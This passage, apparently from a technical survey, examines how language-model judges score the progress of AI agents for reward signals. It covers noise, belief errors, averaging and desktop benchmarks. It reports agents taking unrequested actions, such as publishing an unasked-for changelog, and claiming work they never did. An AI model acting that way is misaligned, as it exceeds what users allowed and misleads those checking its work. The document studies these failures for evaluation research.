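| A new reading of the goal | The score moves when the judge lists different conditions | Give every call the same list of conditions |
| An error about the environment | The score drops when the judge forgets a fact and recovers when it remembers | Give the judge the true state |
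| Wording or length of the log | Two logs with the same facts get different scores | Reword the log or add irrelevant steps |
| A changing standard | The judge lists the same facts and conditions but gives a new number | Define the numbers, or have the judge compare two steps directly |

The score can jump a lot just because the judge interprets the goal differently from one step to the next. Suppose that at step 2 the judge divides the potato task into four milestones: finding the potato, taking it, heating it and putting it on the table. The agent has reached two of them, so the score is 50. At step 3, the judge counts only whether the potato is hot and whether it is on the table. Neither is true yet, so the score falls to 0, even though the agent has just reached the microwave. Both interpretations are reasonable, but when the judge switches between them, the change in score doesn't measure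 the agent's progress.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports a similar problem, which it calls situational preference, in judges that compare chatbot answers. A judge may favor brevity in one pair of answers and detail in another pair for the same question. When the judge had to write its criteria once per question and reuse them, reversals caused by swapping the order of two answers fell by 16.1%, and contradictions in the overall ranking fell by 11.0%. Shifting criteria therefore explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

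The effect of a changing standard is harder to isolate. The same paper checked how often a judge's separate scores agreed with its direct comparisons. When the answers came from models of very different ability, the two methods agreed 78% of the time with GPT-5-Chat as the judge and 69% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all the answers came from one model, agreement fell to 42% and 33%. Some of these disagreements probably occurred because the separate scores were tied. Consecutive steps of an attempt resemble answers from one model, because the judge has to distinguish two nearly identical situations.

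The wording of a request also affects the score. Verma and colleagues found that asking for a separate score on each aspect of a tool call raised one judge's agreement with the checking program by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With a different judge and agent, the gain was smaller, and on hard tasks it became a loss of 0.8 points. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the request stayed the same from step to step, so its wording can't by itself cause a jump, but the wording of the log does change. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that a model can choose different actions after two histories that imply the same facts, because the text differs. A progress score could change for the same reason.

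Length has a less predictable effect. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested judges on agents' trajectories and found fairly stable accuracy below 4,000 tokens but a sharp drop above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) studied long documents and found that accuracy fell with length on some datasets but not on others. Shen and colleagues' judges could read at most 8,192 tokens, so the drop above 32,000 can't explain the volatility they saw, but it could affect an agent that works for hours.

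Some drops in the score are correct. For example, the score should fall if the agent puts the hot potato in the fridge. Counting every drop as noise would therefore overstate how noisy a judge's scores are.

### When the judge loses track of the facts

A model can make several kinds of errors about the environment. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) compared a model's record of what two speakers believed during a search task with a correct record. The model sometimes left out a belief, added one that nothing in the dialogue supported, or got a detail wrong, such as recording a green box in a room where the speaker believed there was a pink one.

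Leaving out a fact can distort a score as easily as inventing one. If the judge's reasoning at step 5 omits that the agent heated the potato, the score might be 40 instead of 85. A stateless judge doesn't carry the omission into the next call, so one mistake can cause a drop and then a rise.

A mistaken belief that persists can bias the scores without making them jump. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "belief drift" for small errors that accumulate until an agent's beliefs no longer match its environment. In its example, an agent is sure a key is in a box, opens the box and finds it empty, but doesn't revise its belief and keeps searching the same place. A judge with the same belief could give steady scores that were all too high.

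Judges also mistake an agent's words for finished work. *OmniStepBench* (2026) had a second model review suspicious positive scores and found 143 that the record of the agent's actions didn't support. The most common pattern involved agents stuck in loops.

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that belief errors can hide real progress. Its agents must ask questions to solve a task. In one task, the agent works out a user's hidden preferences by asking about pairs of items. In the other, it questions a simulated patient and chooses among possible answers to a medical question. Success depends on asking good questions and using the replies to update a set of beliefs.

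To separate these two skills, the researchers kept the agent's questions and the replies the same and changed only how the beliefs were updated. They compared the updates of their agent, a Qwen2.5-7B model, with those of a stronger method, such as a hand-written rule or a frontier reasoning model. Informative questions correlated much more strongly with higher rewards under the stronger updates than under the agent's own, where the correlation was weak. The questions had produced useful information, but they appeared to achieve little because the agent hadn't absorbed it.

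In training, this can leave the agent stuck, a problem Zou and colleagues call information self-locking. The agent gets little credit for good questions, so it doesn't learn to ask them. Its poor questions then bring in little evidence, so the agent has few chances to improve its updates.

The same reasoning applies to progress scores, although the experiment didn't test a prompted judge. If a judge doesn't account for the reply to a good question, the score doesn't rise and the question gets no reward. If the judge only accounts for the fact in that reply three steps later, a different action gets the credit.

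Zou and colleagues mark decisions as helpful or unhelpful instead of asking for a precise score. They base this on simple evidence, such as whether the patient revealed anything new, and shift credit from unhelpful decisions to helpful ones. This improved final performance by up to 60 points across nine tasks. Knowing the direction of a change can be enough for training, even without a reliable estimate of its size.

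### Why differences are noisier than levels

Volatility does the most damage when the reward is the change in score, because each change contains the errors of two scores. Suppose each score equals the true progress plus an error. Assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ of 0.1, or 10 points out of 100. The standard deviation of the difference between two scores is then

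√(σ² + σ²) = σ√2 ≈ 0.14

If the true gain is g, the difference has the wrong sign with probability

Φ(−g / (σ√2))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. In a six-step task like the potato task, each step gains 1/6, and about 12% of the differences have the wrong sign. In a 30-step task, each step gains 1/30, and the share rises to about 41%, not much better than tossing a coin.

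The same judge would look good if we checked only its scores. Over an expert's 30-step attempt, the scores would have a correlation of about 0.94 with true progress, which corresponds to an EPIC distance of about 0.17, roughly half the average distance of gpt-oss-20b on RewardPrediction. Yet around 12 of the 30 steps would earn a negative reward, even though each brought the agent closer to its goal.

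Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because consecutive logs share most of their text. If the errors of neighbouring scores have a correlation r, the standard deviation of the difference becomes

σ√(2(1 − r))

If the errors in consecutive scores have a correlation of r = 0.8, the standard deviation of the error in their difference is about 0.06. About 0.4% of differences then have the wrong sign in the six-step task, and about 30% do in the 30-step task. Shared errors make step rewards more reliable, and an error that is the same at every step cancels completely. Negative correlation would make the differences noisier. The percentages would also change if the errors weren't normally distributed or if the scores were rounded, since rounding turns many small gains into zero.

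*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial about using language models to rate language learners, distinguishes errors that move every score up or down together from errors that change the order of the scores. A judge that scores every step 10 points too high still gives the right differences between steps, but if its scores become inflated by another 10 points once the potato is hot, the heating step is credited with 10 points too many.

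An isolated scoring error distorts two rewards in opposite directions. If the judge scores step 3 too high by 0.1, the reward for step 3 is 0.1 too high and the reward for step 4 is 0.1 too low. A spike in the score followed by an equal drop therefore suggests noise, whereas after a real setback the score stays low until the agent repairs the damage. This test can fail because a changed interpretation of the goal can also affect the scores for several steps.

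### What averaging repairs

The obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the average. If n scores have independent random errors with variance σ² and the same bias b, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n

Averaging reduces only the second term, the random error. Suppose a judge always marks the potato as hot too early, which adds 0.3 to its score, and also has random errors of 0.1. Averaging 25 scores instead of using one lowers its typical error only from about 0.316 to 0.301, because the extra 24 calls remove most of the random error but not the mistake about the potato.

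Averaging also takes many scores when the gains are small, because the noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of scores. Each gain in a 30-step task is a fifth as large as in the six-step task, so reducing the share of wrong signs from 41% to 12% would take 25 independent scores for every step.

Repeated calls also need a higher temperature than Shen and colleagues used, which adds the noise that averaging then removes. Changing the prompt's wording tests a different source of error from repeating the same prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variation caused by items, prompt wording, repetition, temperature and choice of model. Averaging over several wordings reduces the error from wording, but the error from the choice of model remains however many times that model is called.

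Using different models can help if their biases point in different directions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model was the largest source of disagreement when judges rated sentiment and toxicity. Groups of two or three different judges had less bias than a single judge, but larger groups were little better.

One reason is that judges tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is roughly

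n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 in its main group of ten judges. The most accurate frontier judges had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured panels that used one model several times. The table applies the formula to ten judges in each case.

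| Type of panel | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Main group in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Frontier judges | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| One MiniMax model, repeated | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.4 |
| One Qwen3 model, repeated | 0.94 to 0.97 | just over 1 |

Asking the same Qwen3 model ten times gives hardly more information than asking it once. With a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used a different method and found similarly that its nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and that no way of weighting their votes could recover more.

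Voting therefore brings modest gains at best. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a panel of three weaker models was up to 15% more consistent than its best member, while a panel of three strong models gained 2% to 7%. Verma and colleagues found that six judges together were no more accurate than the best one alone.

Some developers use these methods in training anyway. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes phone-operating agents whose rewards come from a majority vote over several calls to a judge. In robotics, *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) smooths a model's noisy progress estimates before using them as rewards. Smoothing over time needs no extra calls, but it can shift credit for a real event to later steps. If the program averages each score with the two before it, heating the potato earns only a third of its credit at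 the right step, and the next two actions get the rest.

### Comparing each fault with a clean run

A judge's accuracy is also hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated customer-support desk where a script handles refund requests correctly. A program then makes one change to a correct run, such as issuing a refund without checking the customer's eligibility, and replays it. The test set contains 300 runs with one fault each and 100 clean runs. Because every faulty run comes from a known clean one, the experiment can show whether the judge reacts to the fault itself.

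The usual measure is recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. One judge, Qwen2.5-14B, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six types of fault don't change the reply, so the judge's input was the same as for the clean run and it couldn't detect them. Its recall on these faults was still between 34% and 76%.

The judge tended to flag certain replies whether or not the run was faulty, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean runs that the judge flagged from the share of matching faulty runs that it flagged, and calls the result paired discrimination. Paired discrimination was zero for the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged.

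When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. A follow-up experiment separated the effect of the extra text from the effect of the instruction. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, paired discrimination was 0.69. Telling it to check each step raised this to 1.00, though no instruction could help when the steps were hidden. The 0.31 gain matters for Shen and colleagues' prompts because they tell the judge to review the history but not to check each step.

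The careful judge still missed most faults of one type, which adds an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply. It caught an apology offering a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three invented sentences in only 1 of 42 cases. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the log. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

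Taking a majority vote over three samples at a temperature of 0.7 increased the time per run from about 10 to 30 seconds, with no measurable improvement. The vote missed 42 invented promises, 32 of which none of the three samples had flagged. In those 32 cases, the judge made the same mistake all three times, which corresponds to the bias term in the averaging formula.

Scores can also change with the software that runs the model, even when the prompt and the model stay the same. Two months after the original experiment, Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with a newer version of that software. The judge's recall on the four undetectable types fell to between 20% and 26%, and it flagged 23 clean runs instead of 33. Paired discrimination remained zero, so the comparison with clean runs was much more stable than recall.

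These results come from one simulated desk and small models, and the faults are tidier than real ones. When a language model ran the desk itself, 13 of its 60 attempts contained faults that a checking program could detect, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13. Still, the design would work well for testing progress scores. A researcher could give a judge two potato logs that differ only in whether the microwave worked, and measure the gap between the scores, which would not widen if the judge scored both logs generously.

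### Steady scores can still be wrong

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But the correlation between the model's scores and the average of nine human ratings was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, because their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. On average, Llama scored the answers 23 points too high and Qwen scored them 10 points too high.

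*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a judge's scores didn't change at all between runs, which gave a reliability of 1.000. A useless judge would get the same reliability if its scores were equally consistent. The paper recommends changing the wording of the scoring instructions, which can reveal a sensitivity to wording that repeated calls with the same prompt can't.

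A second judge can reveal errors that repeating the first judge's assessment would not. Ayyagari took 15 pairs of models in which one should plausibly outperform the other, based on their makers' descriptions, public rankings and similar evidence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of the expected results held on all ten runs, but only 8 held with every judge that evaluated them.

A smooth progress curve is also weak evidence that the estimates are good. A program that only counts steps never gives a falling score, even though it uses no information about the task. Ma and colleagues therefore also compared the progress estimates of agents that succeeded with those of agents that failed. For their baseline agents, small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the average gap at intermediate steps was between −0.01 and 1.86 percentage points. Estimates made after the attempt had gaps of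 6 to 32 points, but by then the model had access to the outcome.

Training can even make an agent's beliefs steadier by making it rely less on evidence. Zou and colleagues replaced every reply from their simulated patients with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's score by 10.75 points before training (from 41.25 to 30.50) but by only 5.50 points after training (from 61.00 to 55.50), so the trained agent made less use of what the patients told it. With training, a measure of how consistently the agent kept its beliefs rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

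## Where do the estimates fail in open-ended environments?

Shen and colleagues write that a prompted judge's implicit tracking of an agent's progress works slightly better when a task resembles a checklist, as in TextWorld, and "breaks down in open-ended environments". An environment is open-ended when nobody can list in advance the conditions for success, the useful actions and the routes to the goal. A desktop computer with a web browser is a typical example.

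The paper's experiments can't settle the matter because all five environments are closed simulators, in which a program defines every object and possible effect. The paper also doesn't specify which of the five count as open-ended, and only TextWorld clearly stood out in the results. Better evidence comes from other 2026 studies of agents that use desktops, phones, websites and search engines, and it supports part of the claim. Judges can recognise a finished checklist item even on a real desktop, but they are much worse at telling whether there has been progress on an unfinished one.

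### Finished and unfinished subgoals

Wang and colleagues split 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals for OSWorld-Pro, the desktop benchmark from September 2026. One task is to create a quarterly business review with a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation. Its 13 subgoals include inserting a bar chart and adding an agenda slide. Annotators answered four questions about every step of an agent's attempt at each task, producing more than 67,000 labels. The table compares these labels with those of a second person, the reviewer, and those of the best judge.

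| Question about each step | Reviewer | GPT-5.6-Sol, maximum reasoning | GPT-5.6-Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 67.5 |
| Did the step make progress on it? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.5 |
| Did the step complete it? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 67.8 |

The scores are macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight, so a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common answer. On feasibility, for example, always answering "yes" would score only about 46.

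With enough reasoning, the judge nearly matches the reviewer on completion. The figure of 94.3 is slightly high because Wang and colleagues count a step only if the judge first answered the question about progress correctly. But on another measure without this restriction, the judge still got the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right, compared with 95.6% for the reviewer.

This result fits Shen and colleagues' remark about checklists. OSWorld-Pro's environment is open-ended, but the judge received the subgoals as a numbered list, so it didn't have to work out what the instruction required and can check each item reliably.

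Rewarding only completed subgoals gives a coarse signal, however. About 11% of steps complete a subgoal, while 60% advance one. In an attempt of average length (55 steps), this scheme would reward about 6 steps and ignore about 27 others that also helped. Rewarding those steps requires the judge's answer about progress, which is much less reliable.

Part of the gap on progress may come from how progress is defined. The annotators' guidelines count a step as progress only if it produces an observable change. Checking one's work generally doesn't count unless it reveals something important, such as a mistake in the previous approach. The judge's prompt contains none of these rules. People also agree less about progress and feasibility than about the other two questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for feasibility, compared with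 0.94 for completion and 0.99 for the subgoal being worked on. Wang and colleagues give the example of a step that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, where either answer is reasonable.

The judge's ability also matters. At maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna, the smallest of the three judges, had a progress score of 52.8, compared with 69.2 for Terra and 74.7 for Sol. All three read the whole attempt before labelling any of it, so a judge that scores each step as it happens would have less information.

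### Steps in research and customer service

*AgentProcessBench*, from March 2026, covers tasks in which an agent acts using text and tools. It contains 1,000 trajectories from five agents, and experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps +1 (helpful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it is also labelled −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

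The table shows the percentage of steps that each of two judges labelled correctly. Gemini was the best judge overall, and Qwen was the best of eleven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The first column of numbers, calculated from the paper's statistics, is roughly the percentage a program would get right by labelling every step +1.

| Tasks | Always +1 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking |
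|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 53 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| GAIA (research on the web) | 38 | 53.1 | 79.7 |
| BFCL (sequences of tool calls) | 77 | 73.2 | 81.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 66 | 71.8 | 83.4 |
| All steps | 63 | 68.5 | 81.6 |

Qwen, the weaker judge, was 20 points less accurate on the open-ended web research than on the tool calls, while Gemini, the stronger one, was only 2 points less accurate. Shen and colleagues' judges had 14 and 20 billion parameters, so the breakdown they claim may be partly due to the small size of their models.

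Both judges gave +1 too often, Qwen more so than Gemini. This bias causes few errors when most steps are good, as in the tool calls. It caused many more in the web research, where most steps were not good.

Gemini's overall accuracy of 81.6% is close to the rate at which people agree. Two experts gave the same label to 89.1% of steps when they could consult the labels of three language models. When other annotators relabelled 100 trajectories without that help, they matched the original labels 84.1% of the time.

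Finding where an attempt first went wrong is harder. Gemini did this correctly in only 65.8% of trajectories, even counting those where it and the experts agreed that there was no error. If the agent misreads a search result at step 3 and the judge doesn't flag the error until step 6, three bad steps get undeserved credit. On the longest quarter of the trajectories, the judges' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points on individual steps and by 11 to 22 points on first errors.

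### Generous judges and strict ones

The tendency to be generous is not universal. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing pairs of desktop tasks. The instructions in each pair are closely related but differ in an important requirement. Swapping the recordings matches each instruction with competent work on the wrong task. In one case, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the file without a problem.

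A judge that only checks whether the work looks coherent would accept both versions. The table shows how often four judges accepted a valid recording and rejected a mismatched one. It covers 528 hard cases, chosen because three other models often misjudged them. In the last two columns, the judge used tools to search the recording and open selected screenshots instead of receiving everything at once.

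| Judge | Valid accepted, no tools | Mismatch rejected, no tools | Valid accepted, tools | Mismatch rejected, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% | 80.7% | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.7% | 65.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.9% | 47.2% | 67.4% | 71.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% | 61.5% | 75.3% | 65.4% |

Without tools, GPT-5.5 was strict, while GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen were generous. Tools raised GPT-5.5's average over the two kinds of case from 68.6% to 80.9%, the best result in the study, but lowered Qwen's from 77.6% to 70.4%. On the 683 easier cases, GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6%.

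The same split appears in phone tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 attempts at tasks in 59 Android apps and tested six ways of judging them with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. When GPT-5-mini was the judge, at least four of five existing judging methods got the same 48 attempts wrong, and 30 of those were successes judged as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78 such attempts, and 71 were failures judged as successes, such as choosing a parking lot that wasn't the nearest one.

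A judge's scores can be too high or too low depending on the model, and even on how the model receives the evidence, so a developer can't assume they are too high and subtract a fixed amount.

### What counts as a step forward?

Suppose an agent has to find a contract that is equally likely to be in any of four folders. With n folders left, it will open (n + 1)/2 of them on average, which is 2.5 at the start. If the contract isn't in the first folder, three remain and the average falls to 2. The failed search has reduced the expected number of folders left to open by 0.5, even though no file has changed.

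The same result is also worse than expected. Before opening the folder, the agent could expect to have 1.5 openings left afterwards, but it now has 2. So even with all the facts right, the reward should be positive if it is based on the change in distance, negative if it is based on how the step compared with expectations, and zero if it is based only on the state of the computer.

The two benchmarks score such steps differently, so a judge that is right on one could be wrong on the other. *AgentProcessBench* gives 0 for reasonable exploration, +1 for a search that has to be exhaustive, and −1 for a redundant attempt. Under the OSWorld-Pro guidelines, which require an observable change, opening the wrong folder would usually not count as progress.

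Judges have trouble labelling exploratory steps even when the prompt defines the labels. In *AgentProcessBench*, both judges in the table were least accurate on neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. One reason is that the value of a search may become clear only later, when the agent uses or ignores what it found. Overall accuracy barely reflects this weakness because only about 5% of the steps are neutral.

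The estimates can also penalize an agent for undoing its own mistake. Suppose a spreadsheet task requires totals, a chart and a saved file. The agent adds the totals but draws the chart from the wrong columns, and a judge that misses the mistake gives a score of two thirds. The score drops to one third when the agent deletes the chart, then returns to two thirds when it draws the correct one. If the reward is the change in score, the agent loses a third for the deletion and gains a third for the new chart. The repair earns nothing overall because the judge had already rewarded the wrong chart.

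An agent sometimes has to undo correct work. In BlocksWorld, a block that is already in the right place may have to come off the stack because the block beneath it is wrong. A planning program can calculate the shortest solution and confirm that removing the block was necessary. No such program exists for desktop tasks, so the judge has to work out from the log why the agent undid correct work.

A judge also has to accept unexpected routes and results. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how hard this is even for hand-written test scripts. Two annotators checked the scripts' verdicts on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at OSWorld's desktop tasks. They found no failed attempts that the scripts had passed, but they agreed that 34 attempts the scripts had failed were successful. In one case, the agent had used typed commands instead of the graphical interface. In another, it had put a new column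 in position D, while the script looked only in column C. When researchers use such scripts as the reference, a judge that correctly accepts these attempts appears wrong.

Judges can be just as rigid. In nine of the 48 errors with GPT-5-mini on phones, the judge failed to recognise an unfamiliar form of success. *AgentProcessBench* describes judges that marked correct steps as wrong because they imposed constraints that weren't in the task. OSWorld-Pro provides little evidence about this problem because it includes only tasks whose subgoals follow one order.

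Invented requirements also distort a score that a judge builds from a list of criteria. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, calculate the score for a web task as

score = points earned / points available

where both sums include only the criteria that apply. If a task has two real criteria worth five points each, an agent that meets both should get 10/10. Adding an invented third criterion lowers this to 10/15, or 0.67. To prevent this, Rosset and colleagues have the model write the criteria from the task alone, before it sees the attempt, and they require criteria that don't overlap. Otherwise one early error can cost points several times over. They estimate that better criteria produced about half of their verifier's improvement in agreement with people.

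### Effects that the record doesn't show

A screenshot shows only part of a computer's state. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists what a screenshot may leave out, including files, databases, application memory and the state of the network. An agent can click "save" and see the window close without any sign of whether the file reached the right folder.

On phones, seven of the 48 GPT-5-mini errors involved a change that the screenshots didn't show. In another twelve, the judges relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed evidence that the agent had finished the task earlier. More screenshots help with the second problem, but they can't reveal something that never appeared on the screen. When Wang, Gu and colleagues gave their own simple judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one, its accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the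 model.

An agent can also complete every requested task but take actions nobody requested. In a 195-step recording from *AgentHorizon*, the agent finished the requested work but also published a changelog that nobody had asked it to publish. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the attempt a success. A progress score doesn't naturally account for this kind of harm, since every requested item is done and the distance to the goal is zero. Rosset and colleagues therefore search each attempt separately for unrequested side effects. These nearly always make the outcome a failure, but they only partly reduce the execution score.

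Irreversible actions make the number of finished subgoals an unreliable measure of distance to the goal. Suppose a task has nine subgoals and the agent completes eight, then overwrites the only copy of the file it needs for the ninth. Counting finished subgoals gives 8/9, or 0.89, but the agent can no longer reach the goal. An agent that had finished only two subgoals and still had the file would be in a better position.

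Sometimes the best next step is to stop and ask the user. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes how to train computer-using agents, has a separate check for "critical points", where the agent should consult the user before acting. Asking a question before making a payment changes nothing on the page, so a judge that looks for observable progress would probably give the agent no credit for asking and some credit for paying without asking.

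### Blocked goals and changing ones

The best judge in OSWorld-Pro did worst at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, and more reasoning made its judgments worse. GPT-5.6-Sol called the subgoal infeasible in 9.7% of its answers without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, compared with 15.3% for the annotators. Wang and colleagues conclude that more reasoning leads models to overestimate what is feasible. They note that feasibility is hard to judge from a limited view, because an option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu.

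The paper's statistics suggest another possible reason, which is that a subgoal's feasibility can change from step to step. Only 2.0% of subgoals are categorized as "attempted but not feasible", and the agents spent an average of 18.8 steps on each, or about 1,060 of roughly 16,800 steps (6%). If the category means subgoals that were never feasible, more than half of the infeasible labels belong to subgoals that annotators considered feasible at some other step. The guidelines allow this because a missing precondition is enough to make a subgoal temporarily infeasible.

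The judge didn't have these guidelines, and it could see the whole attempt. If it took "feasible" to mean "possible at some point", it should have answered "no" on about 6% of steps, which is close to the 5.1% it gave after the most reasoning. Those may not be the same steps, but some of the apparent optimism may come from a different reading of the question.

An agent that keeps attempting an impossible task looks busy, and a judge that doesn't recognise the obstacle may keep rewarding it. In OSWorld-Pro, Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8 and Minimax M3 spent 80.7.

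If a shop has discontinued a product, an agent that searches properly and reports this has done as well as anyone could, but the user still has no product, so it isn't obvious what score the agent should get. Rosset and colleagues use a process score to measure how well the agent carried out the task, and obstacles outside its control don't reduce this score. A separate outcome label records whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page and has no password gets full marks for process and fails on outcome.

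Only the second of these resembles distance to the goal. The first is a judgment about the agent's conduct, so a high process score doesn't mean that the agent is close to succeeding.

Some goals become definite only while the agent is working. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an instruction to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none. Nobody can tell which condition applies until the agent checks what the shop has. Rosset and colleagues mark such criteria as conditional and drop those that turn out not to apply.

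That works well for a finished attempt, but it can distort a score that is updated while the agent is still working. Suppose the user also wants milk, and the milk and each kind of blueberry are worth five points. After buying milk, the agent has 5 of 15 points, or 0.33. When the page shows that the organic blueberries are sold out, the total falls to 10 and the score jumps to 0.50, even though the agent has bought nothing else. Starting with only the organic criterion and replacing it if necessary would keep the total at 10 and avoid the jump, but the judge would have to identify the two criteria as alternatives from the start.

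### Letting the judge look for itself

Hidden effects have the clearest remedy, which is to let the judge inspect the environment. Shi and colleagues found that tools raised the F1 scores of two judges from 2025 by about 13 points on average, on a scale where 100 means no errors, though the benefit varied by type of task.

| Attempts to judge | GPT-5-mini, log only | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, log only | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
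|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 45 | 76 | 58 | 83 |
| Text documents | 48 | 72 | 70 | 79 |
| Spreadsheets | 64 | 82 | 70 | 80 |
| Files and folders | 60 | 68 | 60 | 73 |
| Databases | 66 | 67 | 66 | 73 |
| Research that follows a chain of sources | 68 | 76 | 63 | 82 |
| Research that collects many items | 61 | 66 | 64 | 72 |

For GPT-5-mini, the gains were much larger on office documents than elsewhere. A log of clicks barely shows what a slide now looks like, so opening the file gives the judge a lot of new information. The office results come from only 104 attempts, 24 of them on text documents, so the exact differences are uncertain. Allowing the judge more rounds of tool use also improved its scores, especially when the limit had been low.

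*Fara-1.5* uses a method that takes fewer resources when an agent's task is to change a database. A program lists every row that differs before and after the attempt, and a language model checks whether the list matches the requested change "and nothing else". This catches both missing and unrequested changes. The labels were less noisy than those from Rosset and colleagues' verifier, which *Fara-1.5* uses on live websites. But the method needs a copy of the database from before the attempt, so it works in an environment the developer controls but not on someone else's website.

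In two papers from October 2026, both called VeriCUA, the verifier decides what to look for. In *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (2026), a judge lists checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the record doesn't settle the verdict, a second model called a probe operates the computer to gather evidence, and the judge updates its list. The researchers trained the judge to reach correct verdicts and to use the probe well, so it isn't training-free. An untrained judge could be prompted to use the same three labels, but the published method doesn't show how well it would choose its checks.

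Inspection mainly helps a judge establish facts about the present, such as whether a file exists or a setting is on. The judge can't use it to determine whether opening the wrong folder was sensible, and may not be able to recover what the environment looked like twenty steps earlier. The judges in all these studies also assessed finished attempts, so none had to inspect an environment that an agent was still using.

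*VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration for Computer-Using Agents* (2026) lets the verifier abstain when it can't find enough evidence to judge success or failure, whereas Shen and colleagues' prompts require a number at every step. A progress judge that could abstain would need a rule for filling in the missing scores. The simplest is to keep the previous score until there is new evidence, but this rewards the step that revealed the progress instead of the step that made it.

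## Does writing out the state and the goal steady the signal?

A prompted judge works out the facts and the goal in its free-form reasoning, and a stateless judge repeats this at every step. StateFactory, proposed by Shen and colleagues, instead writes both down in a fixed format and carries them forward. A language model keeps the two records, but the score comes from an embedding model, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can calculate how close two texts are in meaning. On the RewardPrediction benchmark, StateFactory's average EPIC distance was 0.297, compared with 0.322 for the better judge (lower is better). The gain is small, varies by environment and disappears with a weaker language model.

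### Keeping the two records

The first record describes the current state as a list of objects with named attributes. After the agent heats the potato, the entry for potato 1 might include a temperature ("Potato 1 is hot") and a location ("The agent is holding potato 1"). The second record describes the goal in the same format.

The language model updates the records with three prompts at each step. The first prompt extracts the relevant objects from the latest observation. The model must cite the phrase that supports each entry, and it may not copy anything from the goal record, because a goal such as getting a hot potato could easily lead it to record a hot potato too early. If an object doesn't appear in the observation, the model keeps that object's last known state. The second prompt merges the new facts into the running record and removes outdated ones. The third updates the goal.

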